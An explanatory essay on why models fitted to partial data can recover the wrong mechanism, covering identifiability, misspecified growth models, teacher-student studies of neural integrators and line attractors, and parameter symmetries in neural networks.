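# Why a Model That Fits Partial Observations Can Have the Wrong Mechanism

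## What is a mechanism, and when do the data determine it?

The mechanism of a system consists of its parts, the ways they affect one another, and how together they produce its behaviour. Scientists often look for a mechanism by building a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and tuning them until the model reproduces their recordings of the system. A good match shows that the model is one way of producing the recorded behaviour. The system may work differently, because several mechanisms can produce the same recordings and the model may be unable to express the true one. Statisticians, systems biologists and philosophers of science have each studied this problem under their own names. Neural networks have made it more pressing because their parameters, the weights on connections between simple units, can number in the billions, and a network that large can match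 most recordings closely.

Philosophers define mechanisms in many ways, but many accept the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015): parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for some phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, the parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb some of that radiation before it can escape. The philosopher James Woodward also requires that each part follow a rule that still holds when someone manipulates the system, and that one part's rule can be changed without changing the others. It matters which mechanism is true because predicting the effect of a change to the system requires rules that still hold after the change. A formula that merely extends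 past temperatures can forecast well while the atmosphere stays as it is, but it cannot predict what extra carbon dioxide would do.

### Two uses of a fitted model

A fitted model can stand in for another system, such as a planet, a neuron or a brain circuit. Neuroscientists often model brain circuits with a recurrent network, a neural network whose units feed back on one another. Its state depends on both its previous state and the current input, so it can retain information about earlier inputs. People who use a model as a stand-in want to know whether its internal workings resemble those of the target system.

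Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, checked this for planets, where the right answer is known from Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and these forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

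A fitted model can also be the thing that needs explaining. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read human-understandable algorithms off trained networks, and they can inspect every weight and every activation (the value that a unit takes on a given input). According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), such an explanation has two parts, what algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. The location is often given as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. Formally, a circuit needs only a path from some of the inputs to some of the outputs. It starts to explain the behaviour when it reproduces that behaviour by itself and someone has worked out what its components compute.

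A model's mechanism can remain ambiguous even when nothing about the model is hidden. A complete list of weights doesn't explain what the weights do, and more than one explanation may pass the same tests.

### The simplest case: y = a·b·x

Suppose a system takes a number x, multiplies it by a, and multiplies the result by b. Write z for the value in between:

z = a·x, y = b·z, and therefore y = a·b·x.

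An observer who can choose x and record y finds that y always equals 6x. The observer has learned only that ab = 6. The system may have a = 2 and b = 3, a = 1 and b = 6, or a = −12 and b = −0.5. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves every output unchanged, so further measurements of y, however exact, cannot determine a and b separately.

Measuring the intermediate value z = a·x determines both a and b. If x = 1 gives z = 2, then a = 2 and b must be 3. An intervention also works. To intervene is to set part of a system to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and observe the result. If the observer sets z to 1, the output is b, which is 3 in one system and 6 in the other, even though the two systems give the same output for every x without the intervention.

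Measuring z still leaves a undetermined if the instrument reports z in arbitrary units, as z times an unknown factor s, because the data then determine only the product s·a. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) point out in *On structural and practical identifiability* that cell biology laboratories often measure on a relative scale and, for some proteins, lack antibodies that can distinguish the active form from the inactive one.

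Neural networks have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a two-layer linear network in which matrices W₁ and W₂ take the place of a and b. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by that matrix's inverse is a parameter symmetry, meaning that it leaves the output the same for every input.

Philosophers of science use the term "underdetermination" when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill rules out six oranges, which would cost $12, but it fits several other combinations of fruit. New evidence can resolve some cases of underdetermination, but not all of them. For example, Newton's physics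 makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no possible evidence would settle which is true.

The ab = 6 problem is permanent only if the observer can never measure z. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued more generally in 1991 that what scientists can observe changes with their instruments, so two theories that no experiment can distinguish today may become distinguishable later.

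### Identifiability

Statisticians have a more exact notion. Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model, and P_θ for the probability distribution of the observations that the model produces with those parameters. The model is identifiable if, for every pair θ and θ′,

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

In other words, distinct parameter values always yield distinct distributions of the data, as *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) puts it. The definition compares whole distributions, which an observer would know only after unlimited observation, so it does not depend on how much data anyone actually has.

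Identifiability also applies to individual quantities. In the multiplication example, neither a nor b is identifiable, but their product is. Wieland and colleagues call a single parameter globally identifiable if equal outputs imply equal values of that parameter, whatever the other parameters are, and locally identifiable if this holds within some neighbourhood. For example, if y = a²x and the data fix a² = 4, then a is not globally identifiable, because both 2 and −2 fit. It is locally identifiable, because no other value close to 2 fits.

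When a quantity is not identifiable, the data still narrow the candidates to an equivalence class, a set whose members no available observation can tell apart. The size of the class depends on what the observer can do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up does not reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

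Calling a model identifiable without further qualification is therefore a little misleading. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) stresses that identifiability depends on the measurements, the known inputs and the assumptions about starting conditions as well as on the equations. An observer who assumes a = 2 can deduce b = 3 from the same records that previously left b undetermined, but this value of b will be wrong if a is not 2.

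### Three sources of a wrong mechanism

**Structural non-identifiability** remains even with unlimited, noise-free data of the same kind, as in the ab = 6 case. Wieland and colleagues discuss the general case in biology, where internal variables change over time according to differential equations and researchers record only some of these variables, or combinations of them. Changes in some parameters can fully offset a change in another, so the recorded curve stays exactly the same. The hidden variables may change too, for instance by a constant factor.

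More data help here only if they come from a different kind of measurement, as *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains when comparing remedies for structural and practical unidentifiability. Otherwise, the modeller can replace a and b with the single parameter k = ab, which the data do determine, but the model then no longer describes the size of z.

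**Practical non-identifiability** comes from data that are finite, noisy or too uniform. Cell growth offers a small example. In the Richards model, with which Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, generate the data for their opening example, a population of density u grows as

du/dt = r·u·(1 − (u/K)^β).

Here r is the growth rate per cell when the culture is sparse, K is the density at which growth stops, and β governs how crowding slows growth below that density. A perfect record of u over time would determine all three, but different combinations of r and β can fit real data about equally well.

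At half of full density, the growth rate per cell is 0.75 both with r = 1 and β = 2 and with r = 1.5 and β = 1. At 40% of full density the two settings give 0.84 and 0.90, and at 60% they give 0.64 and 0.60, so an experimenter with noisy measurements from that range will struggle to tell them apart. At 10% the rates are 0.99 and 1.35, so measuring a sparser culture would distinguish the settings faster than taking more measurements near half density.

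The profile likelihood helps distinguish practical from structural non-identifiability. The modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the error of the best fit. If the parameter is identifiable, the plot has a minimum and rises far enough on both sides to rule out more distant values. If the parameter is structurally non-identifiable, the plot is flat because the other parameters compensate perfectly. If it is practically non-identifiable, the plot typically has a minimum but never rises far enough on one side to rule out any value there.

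**Misspecification** means that the fitted model cannot express the true mechanism. Modellers sometimes introduce it while solving a practical problem. When r and β trade off, they often fix β at 1, which reduces the Richards model to the logistic growth curve and makes r easy to estimate.

Browning and colleagues tried this on artificial data with known parameters, r = 1 and β = 2. They simulated cultures that began at different densities and fitted the logistic model to each. The fits were excellent, and each gave a precise estimate of r, but the estimate depended strongly on the starting density. A biologist comparing two of these cultures would have concluded that the cells differed, when they were identical.

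Since 1 − (u/K)² = (1 + u/K)(1 − u/K), the true process looks like logistic growth with a rate of r(1 + u/K), which rises from r in a sparse culture to 2r in a full one. The error arises because the logistic model allows only a constant rate, so the best-fitting value is a compromise across the densities the culture passed through. If the culture starts dense, it never passes through low densities, and the fitted rate reflects only the higher rates.

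Misspecification is the most dangerous of the three because it lacks the usual warning signs. Non-identifiability tends to produce wide error bars or inconsistent fits. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* therefore checks practical identifiability by restarting the fitting from many random parameter values and seeing whether the runs converge on the same answer. A logistic fit to Richards data could easily pass that check and still be wrong, and more data of the same kind would only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. Browning and colleagues recommend looking for patterns in the residuals, the differences between model and data, and testing the model on data not used in the fit. In their example, changing the starting density is enough to expose the problem.

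### The levels at which mechanisms differ

Two systems can differ in their weights (how strongly one part affects another), their wiring (which parts affect which), their dynamics (how activity changes over time) or their algorithm (which steps the computation takes and which intermediate quantities it uses). They can differ at one of these levels without differing at the next. A claim to have found "the" mechanism is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies the level.

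Systems with different weights can have the same wiring. The systems with a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both pass x through two multiplications in a row. Likewise, swapping two units in a network's hidden layer, together with all their connections, reorders the list of weights but only exchanges two labels in the wiring diagram.

Networks with different wiring can have the same dynamics. Suppose two units are unconnected, and at each time step the first keeps 0.9 of its activity and the second keeps 0.5. In a second pair, each unit keeps 0.7 of its own activity and receives 0.2 of its partner's. The sum of the connected units' activities then shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and their difference by a factor of 0.5, so both pairs contain the same slow decay and the same fast one. Each decay occurs in a single unit in the unconnected pair but is spread over both units in the connected pair.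 Someone who records only the slow signal sees identical curves.

The same wiring diagram can also produce very different dynamics. If a single unit feeds back on itself, its activity fades within a few steps when the feedback weight is 0.5, stays constant when the weight is 1, and grows without limit when the weight is 2.

Different dynamics can also implement the same algorithm. A recurrent network can hold a number for a second by keeping it in a unit that sustains its own activity, or by passing it along a row of units that are each active only briefly. In both cases, the algorithm is to store the number and report it later.

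Finally, different algorithms can give the same outputs. A model can compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answer, but they compute different intermediate quantities. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they name the same algorithm but place it in different parts of the network.

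In a larger example of a difference in algorithm, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026, *From Kepler to Newton*) trained transformers on simulated planetary orbits and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from each network's internal activity. With two past positions, the formula recovered the gravitational force almost exactly (R² about 0.999) and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred, it recovered the ellipse's dimensions better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9).

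Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-memory network uses a Newtonian method, computing a force and stepping forward, while the long-memory network uses a Keplerian one, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. The long-memory network made better long-range predictions, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the network without the force law.

Their reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is observational. Joshi and colleagues insist that recovering a quantity from a network's activity shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Establishing that these networks compute with forces or with ellipses would require changing the internal value and seeing whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

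## How can unobserved parts lead a fitted model to the wrong mechanism?

Neuroscientists can record up to tens of thousands of neurons at once, but most circuits in the cortex contain far more. Such recordings are an example of partial observation, which means recording only some of a system's variables, or recording it under only some conditions. To learn about the whole circuit, researchers often train a recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity, then analyse that network in place of the brain. Recovering individual connections this way is extremely difficult, even with a recording of every neuron. Researchers more modestly hope that the trained network will show how the circuit's activity changes over time, for example which patterns fade quickly and which persist.

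Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, used artificial circuits to test whether a model fitted to partial recordings has the right mechanism. They simulated a network with a known mechanism (the teacher), recorded some of its units, fitted a second network (the student) to the recording, and compared the two. Some students reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly but used a different mechanism from the teacher's.

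### Two circuits that hold a number in memory

The main test case is an integrator, a circuit that adds up its input over time and retains the total. The brain needs one to hold the eyes still, because the commands for eye movements specify velocities and something has to add these up into a position. A single neuron's activity fades quickly, so most explanations of this memory rely on the connections between neurons. Qian and colleagues compared two well-known proposals, which share one equation:

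τ ż = −z + Jz + bu.

Here z lists the activities of D units, ż is their rate of change, u is the input, and b gives how strongly the input reaches each unit. The matrix J holds the connection weights between units. The time constant τ is the time a single unit's activity would take, without input or connections, to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

Connections can make activity last longer. They return some patterns of activity, the eigenvectors of J, with the same shape but multiplied by a number λ, the eigenvalue. If λ is real, the pattern fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0 it fades as fast as activity in an isolated unit, with λ = 0.9 it lasts ten times as long, and with λ = 1 it never fades.

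A **line attractor** is a line of states in which a network's activity stays constant, which lets the network hold a continuous value in memory. In the classic version, each of D units excites every other unit with a weight of 1/(D − 1). If all units have an activity of 3, each receives exactly 3 from the others, which offsets its own decay. The same holds for any other shared level, so that level can store any number, while differences between units die away. This works only if one eigenvalue of the weight matrix is almost exactly 1. At 0.99 the memory fades with a time constant of 100τ, at 0.98 the time constant is 50τ, and above 1 the activity grows without limit.

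A **feedforward chain** passes activity from one stage to the next, and no stage sustains its own activity. In the simplest version, each unit receives input from the next higher-numbered unit with a weight of 1, so signals travel from unit D down to unit 1. Each stage gains the activity that the previous one loses, so the total stays constant until the signal reaches the end. The memory lasts roughly Dτ and is much less sensitive to small errors in the weights.

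The chain has a longer memory than an isolated unit, even though its eigenvalues are all zero, which would suggest that the two forget equally fast. The eigenvalues don't reflect this memory because they describe patterns that keep their shape, and activity in a chain changes shape as it moves along.

Such a network is called non-normal. A matrix J is normal if JJᵀ = JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is J with the direction of every connection reversed. In a normal network, the eigenvectors are at right angles, and each pattern fades independently of the others. In a non-normal network, one pattern can feed another, so activity can grow or linger for a while even when every eigenvalue corresponds to quick decay.

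### The same diagnosis for both circuits

Qian and colleagues built both integrators with 500 units, and both solved the same integration task. In the line attractor, the largest eigenvalue was 0.999 and all the others were 0.2, which gives time constants of 1,000τ and 1.25τ. In the chain, each stage was a pattern spread across all the neurons, so the sequence would not be apparent from recordings of individual neurons. They also connected every stage directly to the last one. This concentrated the chain's activity in a few patterns, as in the line attractor, so the number of active patterns would not reveal which mechanism a network used.

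The researchers then recorded 25 units (5%) of each network for 50τ and fitted a latent linear dynamical system to the recordings. Such a model has a few unrecorded, or latent, variables that evolve by a linear equation, and it treats each unit's activity as a weighted sum of them. The fitted models had five latent variables, and the fitting procedure received the true input signal.

Both fits matched the recorded activity very well. To interpret them, Qian and colleagues used the line attractor score, which compares the two longest time constants in the fitted model:

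score = log₂(τ̂₁/τ̂₂).

A score of 1 means the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next slowest. Researchers have treated scores above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in each lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest.

This diagnosis is right for the real line attractor, though the student underestimated the longest time constant (the teacher's own score works out to about 9.6). It is wrong for the chain, whose true score is 0 because all its patterns have the same time constant.

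The error is visible in a flow field, a map of where activity would move next from each possible state. The student's flow field resembled the teacher's for the line attractor but not for the chain. An experimenter studying a brain could not make this comparison because they would have only the student's flow field.

Qian and colleagues also tried delay embeddings, which use past values of the recorded variables to make up for the missing ones. The embeddings did not appear to distinguish the two circuits either.

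The student's size may explain this result. If each stage holds a signal for about τ, a chain of five stages can hold it for about 5τ, far less than the teacher's 500 stages can. The student is therefore misspecified for the chain. The only other way for a small linear model to produce a long memory is an eigenvalue close to 1.

### How missing units turn into false connections

To work out exactly what the student learns, Qian and colleagues turned to a simpler setting in which random noise drives every unit equally. The teacher has D units and weights B, and the student has d units and weights A:

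τ ż = −z + Bz + ξ(t),

τ ẋ = −x + Ax + η(t),

where ξ and η are the noise. This is a generous test. The noise pushes the teacher in all directions, so one long recording covers its whole range of behaviour, and the student's units follow the same equation as the teacher's. The student simply has fewer of them.

With an unlimited recording of d units, the fitted weights are

Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹.

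The symbols have the following meanings:

- Â is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate of A, the most probable set of student weights given the recording and a prior, which is an assumption brought to the data and not learned from them.
- B is the teacher's weight matrix.
- S is the covariance matrix of the teacher's activity. Its entry for units i and j is the average product of their activities, which fluctuate around zero.
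- P picks out the recorded units, so PSPᵀ is the covariance matrix of those units alone.
- ρ is the strength of the prior, which here favours small weights, and I is the identity matrix.

This is a linear regression that predicts the input each recorded unit receives from the network, using only the recorded units' activities. If the recording includes every unit and ρ shrinks to zero, the estimate equals B and the student is a perfect copy.

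If some units are missing, it helps to split the matrices into recorded units (r) and hidden units (h). With ρ → 0, the formula becomes

Â = B_rr + B_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹.

The term B_rr contains the true connections among the recorded units. In the other term, B_rh contains the connections from hidden to recorded units, and S_hr S_rr⁻¹ gives the best linear estimate of the hidden activity from the recorded activity. The hidden units' influence therefore appears in the student as connections from the recorded units that correlate with them, whether or not those recorded units affect the hidden ones.

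### A chain with one visible unit

The smallest example needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose an observer records just the last unit of a chain, the one that every signal reaches at the end. Set τ = 1 and scale the noise so that an isolated unit has a variance of 1. Let v be the variance of the last unit and c its covariance with the unit before it. The student has one unit and one weight, a connection from that unit to itself, and the formula reduces to

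Â = c/v.

If the chain has only one unit, nothing feeds into it, so the student is correct, with Â = 0 and a time constant of 1.

If the chain has two units, the hidden unit receives only noise and has a variance of 1. The covariance c between the two units changes at a rate of −2c + 1, because both activities decay while the hidden unit adds its activity to the recorded unit's. It settles at c = 1/2. The recorded unit's variance v changes at a rate of −2v + 2c + 2, where the three terms come from decay, input from the hidden unit and noise, so it settles at v = 1 + c = 1.5. The student's weight is therefore 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, and its time constant is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

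The relation v = 1 + c holds for a chain of any length, which makes the student's time constant, 1/(1 − Â), equal to v. The formula that Qian and colleagues derive for the chain's covariances then gives a sum with one term per unit:

v = 1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …

| Units in the chain | Largest teacher eigenvalue | Student's weight Â | Student's time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
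| 3 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11.3 |

For long chains the time constant is close to 2√(D/π), so it grows without limit as the chain gets longer. The student's only unit excites itself, although no unit in the teacher does. In their conference slides, Qian and colleagues call this a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a connection from a neuron to itself). A longer recording would not remove this self-connection, because the formula already assumes a recording of unlimited length.

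The student, a unit with self-connection Â driven by the same noise, has a variance of 1/(1 − Â), which is exactly v. Comparing only the size of the fluctuations would therefore reveal no error.

The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the unit's activity at one time and its activity s time units later, is different. For the two-unit chain it is

e^(−s)·(1 + s/3) in the teacher and e^(−2s/3) in the student.

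Both curves start at 1 and initially fall at the same rate, because the regression relates activity to its rate of change at the same moment. The student's correlation then falls more slowly than the teacher's. It is 0.51 compared with the teacher's 0.49 at a lag of 1, 0.14 compared with 0.10 at a lag of 3, and 0.018 compared with 0.007 at a lag of 6.

This example has two problems, missing data and misspecification. A single linear unit can only produce a pure exponential decay, and the teacher's curve is not one. A student with one extra hidden unit could match the curve. Any two-unit linear student that matched it exactly would also have two eigenvalues of zero, like the teacher, because other eigenvalues would give other rates of decay. A perfect recording of the last unit therefore contains enough information to rule out the slow pattern here, but the one-unit student cannot use it.

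### Which teachers the student gets right

Hidden units do less damage when connections are symmetric, meaning that any two units affect each other equally. For a symmetric teacher, with the noise scaled as before, the hidden units' contribution to the student's weights becomes

B_rh (I − B_hh)⁻¹ B_hr.

This expression adds up all the routes by which a signal can leave the recorded units, travel among the hidden ones, and return. These loops exist in the teacher and prolong its activity, so the student's extra connections summarise real feedback, even though the teacher does not contain those connections themselves. In a chain, by contrast, the recorded units at the end send nothing back, so the student's self-connection represents a loop that does not exist.

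In a simple example, the teacher has two units that excite each other with a weight of 0.99. Its eigenvalues are 0.99 and −0.99, so its longest time constant is 100. A student fitted to only one of the units learns a self-connection of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, which gives a time constant of about 50, half the true value. Like the teacher, though, the student holds activity through feedback.

Qian and colleagues prove two general results for unlimited recordings with ρ → 0. If the teacher is normal, the real parts of the student's eigenvalues lie within the range of the teacher's, so the student never overestimates the longest time constant. If the teacher is a symmetric line attractor whose largest eigenvalue is 1 − ε, the student's largest eigenvalue is lower by at most order εD/d, and its second largest does not exceed the teacher's. The student is then also an approximate line attractor if ε is small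 enough.

The guarantee for line attractors assumes that the slow pattern is spread evenly over the neurons. If the pattern mostly involved unrecorded neurons, the bound would be much weaker. For other normal teachers, the result limits how slow the student can be but doesn't ensure that the gaps between its time constants are right, and the line attractor score depends on those gaps.

### Long chains and low-rank networks

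The errors in a chain remain local when the observer records more of it. If the recording covers the last d units, the student learns the correct inputs to all of them except the one that receives its signal from the unrecorded part of the chain. As the chain grows, the student approaches a correct chain of d units in which that unit also excites itself with a weight of 1. The student's largest eigenvalue tends to 1 and the others to 0. In that limit, a student of 25 units would have 624 of its 625 weights right, but the remaining weight would give it a memory that does not decay.

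In real fits, the eigenvalues are less clear-cut because those of a chain are very sensitive to small errors in the weights. An error of size ε can shift the eigenvalues of a d-unit chain by about ε^(1/d), which is more than 0.5 for 25 units and an error of one in a million. Several of the student's eigenvalues may therefore be well above zero. In the simulations, the gap between the two longest time constants of a 25-unit student still widened rapidly once the teacher passed a certain size.

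Low-rank networks fail in a slightly different way. A network has rank r if all the communication between its units passes through r channels. Neuroscientists often use such networks as models of the cortex because their activity stays close to a few patterns. Qian and colleagues studied teachers of the form

B = MNᵀ, with MᵀN = 0.

Each of the r channels reads a combination of activity given by a column of N and writes a pattern given by the matching column of M. The condition MᵀN = 0 means that no channel can read what any channel has written. A signal in the teacher therefore passes through the connections once, gets amplified and dies away, and all the teacher's eigenvalues are zero. When the amplification is strong, r of the student's eigenvalues approach 1. The student then has an r-dimensional surface of states at which activity does not change, which the teacher lacks.

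Changing the connection weight in the two-unit chain from 1 to g shows the effect of the amplification. The same steps as before give a student weight of g²/(g² + 2). For g = 10, this weight is 0.98, so the student's time constant is 51, although the teacher's activity decays within a few time units. At a lag of 5, the teacher's autocorrelation is about 0.04 and the student's is about 0.91.

This error is worse than the one in the long chain, where the last unit does fluctuate slowly and the student is wrong only about the cause. Here the slowness itself is mostly false. In this tiny example, the error would be easy to catch by letting the student run and comparing autocorrelations.

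A wrong mechanism may be harder to notice in larger networks. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in a rank-2 and a rank-3 teacher. The students matched the observed activity almost perfectly but had one false slow direction for the rank-2 teacher and two for the rank-3 teacher. Each count was one fewer than the theory predicts for an unlimited recording, a difference they saw in finite recordings with little noise. Latent linear models fitted to the same activity also had a few greatly inflated time constants, so the problem was not specific to the MAP estimate.

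### False oscillations and resting points in nonlinear networks

In a linear network, an eigenvalue above 1 makes activity grow forever, so the students above never learned such an eigenvalue. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In such a network, an eigenvalue with a real part above 1 only makes the silent state unstable. Activity moves away from silence and ends up, for example, at another fixed point (a state that does not change) or in a limit cycle (a repeating loop of states).

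The main teacher in this experiment had 500 units and rank 2. Its nonzero eigenvalues were 0.5 ± 0.5i. The imaginary part indicates oscillation, and the real part is below 1, which indicates that small oscillations die out. When the researchers recorded 10% of the units and used the MAP method, the student learned a pair of eigenvalues with real parts above 1, so its oscillations sustained themselves instead of dying out as the teacher's did.

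They then checked whether other common fitting methods avoid the error:

- CORNN (convex optimization of recurrent neural networks) turns the fit into a problem that has no misleading local solutions. It uses a slightly different equation for the units, so the researchers changed both teacher and student to match. At 5% recorded, the student had a false limit cycle.
- BPTT (backpropagation through time) runs the student forward and traces its errors back through the time steps to correct the weights.
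- FORCE corrects the weights continually while the network runs. Here the researchers fitted only the first sixth of the recording, because fits to all of it missed prominent features at the start.

All four methods, including MAP, produced the wrong attractor structure, such as false limit cycles. With rank-3 teachers and 5% of the units recorded, students also had stable fixed points that their teachers lacked, or missed ones that their teachers had.

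Because the methods agree, a flaw in any single algorithm is an unlikely explanation. Finding the same attractor with two methods is therefore weak evidence that the attractor is correct, since both methods may share the same bias.

Giving the student extra units to stand in for the unrecorded ones does not necessarily recover the right mechanism. Qian and colleagues added 200 hidden units to a student trained with BPTT on 10% of the units in a non-normal teacher without low-rank structure, and the student still overestimated the eigenvalues. Hidden units reduce the misspecification, but several mechanisms may still fit the recorded activity. However, if the teacher had the study's standard size of 500 units, the enlarged student had only half as many, and a single test cannot rule out that more hidden units would be enough.

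### Why choosing the simplest model favours attractors

A student can be too small because neurons are missing from the recording or because researchers gave it too few latent variables. Researchers usually choose the number of latent variables themselves, and a standard rule is to take the smallest number that explains some fixed share of the variance in the recording. This rule biases the result towards attractors even if the recording includes every neuron, though it seems a sensible precaution against overfitting.

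Variance measures how much activity a pattern contains, and a pattern with little activity can still be an essential step in the mechanism. In the chain from the integration task, most of the variance lies in a few patterns, but the memory depends on hundreds of stages. Qian and colleagues found that the usual rule would select at most two latent variables for either of their integrators. Two stages cannot hold a signal for long, so a two-variable model of slow activity needs an eigenvalue near 1.

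Scientists normally prefer a model that explains the data with fewer variables. The line attractor needs one slow variable and the chain needs hundreds of fast ones, so this preference would lead them to choose the line attractor before testing the two mechanisms against the data. Raising the variance threshold would help only if it let in enough of the chain's stages, and the activity in most stages may be weaker than the noise.

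### Published line attractors

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023), which analysed recordings from a part of the mouse hypothalamus that can trigger attacks. The researchers fitted a switching linear model, which uses a different linear equation in each of several states, and chose the smallest number of states and latent variables that captured 90% of the variance. One of the resulting 7 or 8 latent variables had a time constant of over 100 seconds, and its activity rose as the animals moved from sniffing to mounting to attack.

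Nair and colleagues devised the line attractor score for this work. In their methods section, they treat a score above 1 as the sign of a line attractor, but in their results they count any score above zero. The score compares the longest time constant with the second longest, so it is above zero whenever the two differ, and almost any fitted model would meet the looser criterion.

The method doesn't find line attractors everywhere, since the same analysis of a neighbouring region, the medial preoptic area, gave scores close to zero. These low scores make it likely that the slow activity in the first region is real. They don't show what causes the slowness, because a chain also produces slow activity and gets a high score.

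An ordinary feedforward chain is not an easy alternative explanation, though, because it would need about 10,000 stages to retain information for 100 seconds if each stage lasted 10 milliseconds. Nair and colleagues mention slow chemical signals between neurons, which could produce long time constants with far fewer stages. They acknowledge that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons.

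*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024), by Liu, Nair and colleagues, reports a similar result for female mice during mating. The researchers recorded 16 to 207 units per animal in 15 animals. The longest time constant averaged about 111 seconds and the second longest about 25 seconds, which gives a score of roughly 2.2. To rule out an artefact of the switching model, they also fitted recurrent networks with FORCE and found the same pattern of fixed points. This check is weaker than it looks because FORCE produced false attractors in Qian and colleagues' simulations. The researchers also inhibited neurons in the living animals, which provides a different and stronger kind of evidence.

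A reanalysis of one mouse from the aggression study has the same weakness. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* fits the activity of 104 neurons with two latent variables, a number chosen to make the results easier to display. Both the original type of model and a newer one showed dynamics like a line attractor's "even in such low dimensions". If small models tend to produce attractors, finding one with two variables adds little support for the claim that the brain has one.

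None of this shows that the published claims are wrong. Qian and colleagues did not reanalyse the mouse recordings, and in their simulations the student correctly identified some line attractors from 5% of the units. The simulations show that a good fit and a high score cannot distinguish a line attractor from some other mechanisms. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues later tested the attractor directly by stimulating selected neurons in the aggression circuit (*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, 2024).

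### How far the results reach

Qian and colleagues show in simulations that the error can happen under common conditions, but they describe these simulations as "proofs of concept rather than claims regarding frequency". How often the error happens in practice depends on how many brain circuits are strongly non-normal, which the study doesn't try to estimate. Many of the mathematical results are approximations for very large teachers, very strong amplification or unlimited recordings, although the simulations with finite recordings support the same conclusion.

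The simulations were easier than real experiments in several ways. The student's units usually obeyed the same equation as the teacher's, and the input was either known or pure noise. Brain recordings also involve inputs from unmeasured regions, and calcium imaging, a common way to record many neurons, can smooth out fast changes in activity. An unmeasured input that rises slowly could look like a slow pattern inside the circuit. The study leaves out this additional source of error and considers only single recordings in which the experimenter cannot repeat the same trial.

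Recording more neurons should help, but perhaps only slowly. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) studied a toy model of a circuit with two stable states. As long as the recorded neurons were a small part of the circuit, the error in the estimated growth rate of activity was proportional to the circuit's timescale divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. Halving the error would therefore take four times as many neurons, and a process ten times slower would need a hundred times as many for the same accuracy. They conclude that predicting a circuit's activity over seconds may require recording millions of neurons.

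## Which different parameter settings give exactly the same outputs?

A student network can have the same size and equations as its teacher, and give exactly the same outputs on every possible input, but still have different weights. Some of these differences are harmless, such as numbering the same neurons in a different order. Others change what happens when an experimenter removes a neuron.

### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

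Take a small network with one input x, two hidden tanh units and the output

y = 2·tanh(x) + 3·tanh(2x).

The first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2, and the second has 2 and 3. Swapping the units along with their weights reorders the two terms of the sum and leaves y unchanged. A layer of n units has n! orderings, so three units have 6 orderings.

Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged. For example, −2·tanh(−x) equals 2·tanh(x). Each unit can be flipped independently, so a layer of n units has n!·2ⁿ equivalent settings, where n! counts the ways to reorder the units. Three units have 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent settings, and ten have about 3.7 billion.

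Many networks use ReLU units instead, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Flipping signs can change the output of these networks, because at x = 1, 3·ReLU(2x) is 6 and −3·ReLU(−2x) is 0. However, the output stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) are multiplied by any positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. For example, 3·ReLU(2x), 6·ReLU(x) and 0.6·ReLU(10x) are the same function. Each ReLU unit therefore has a continuous range of equivalent settings.

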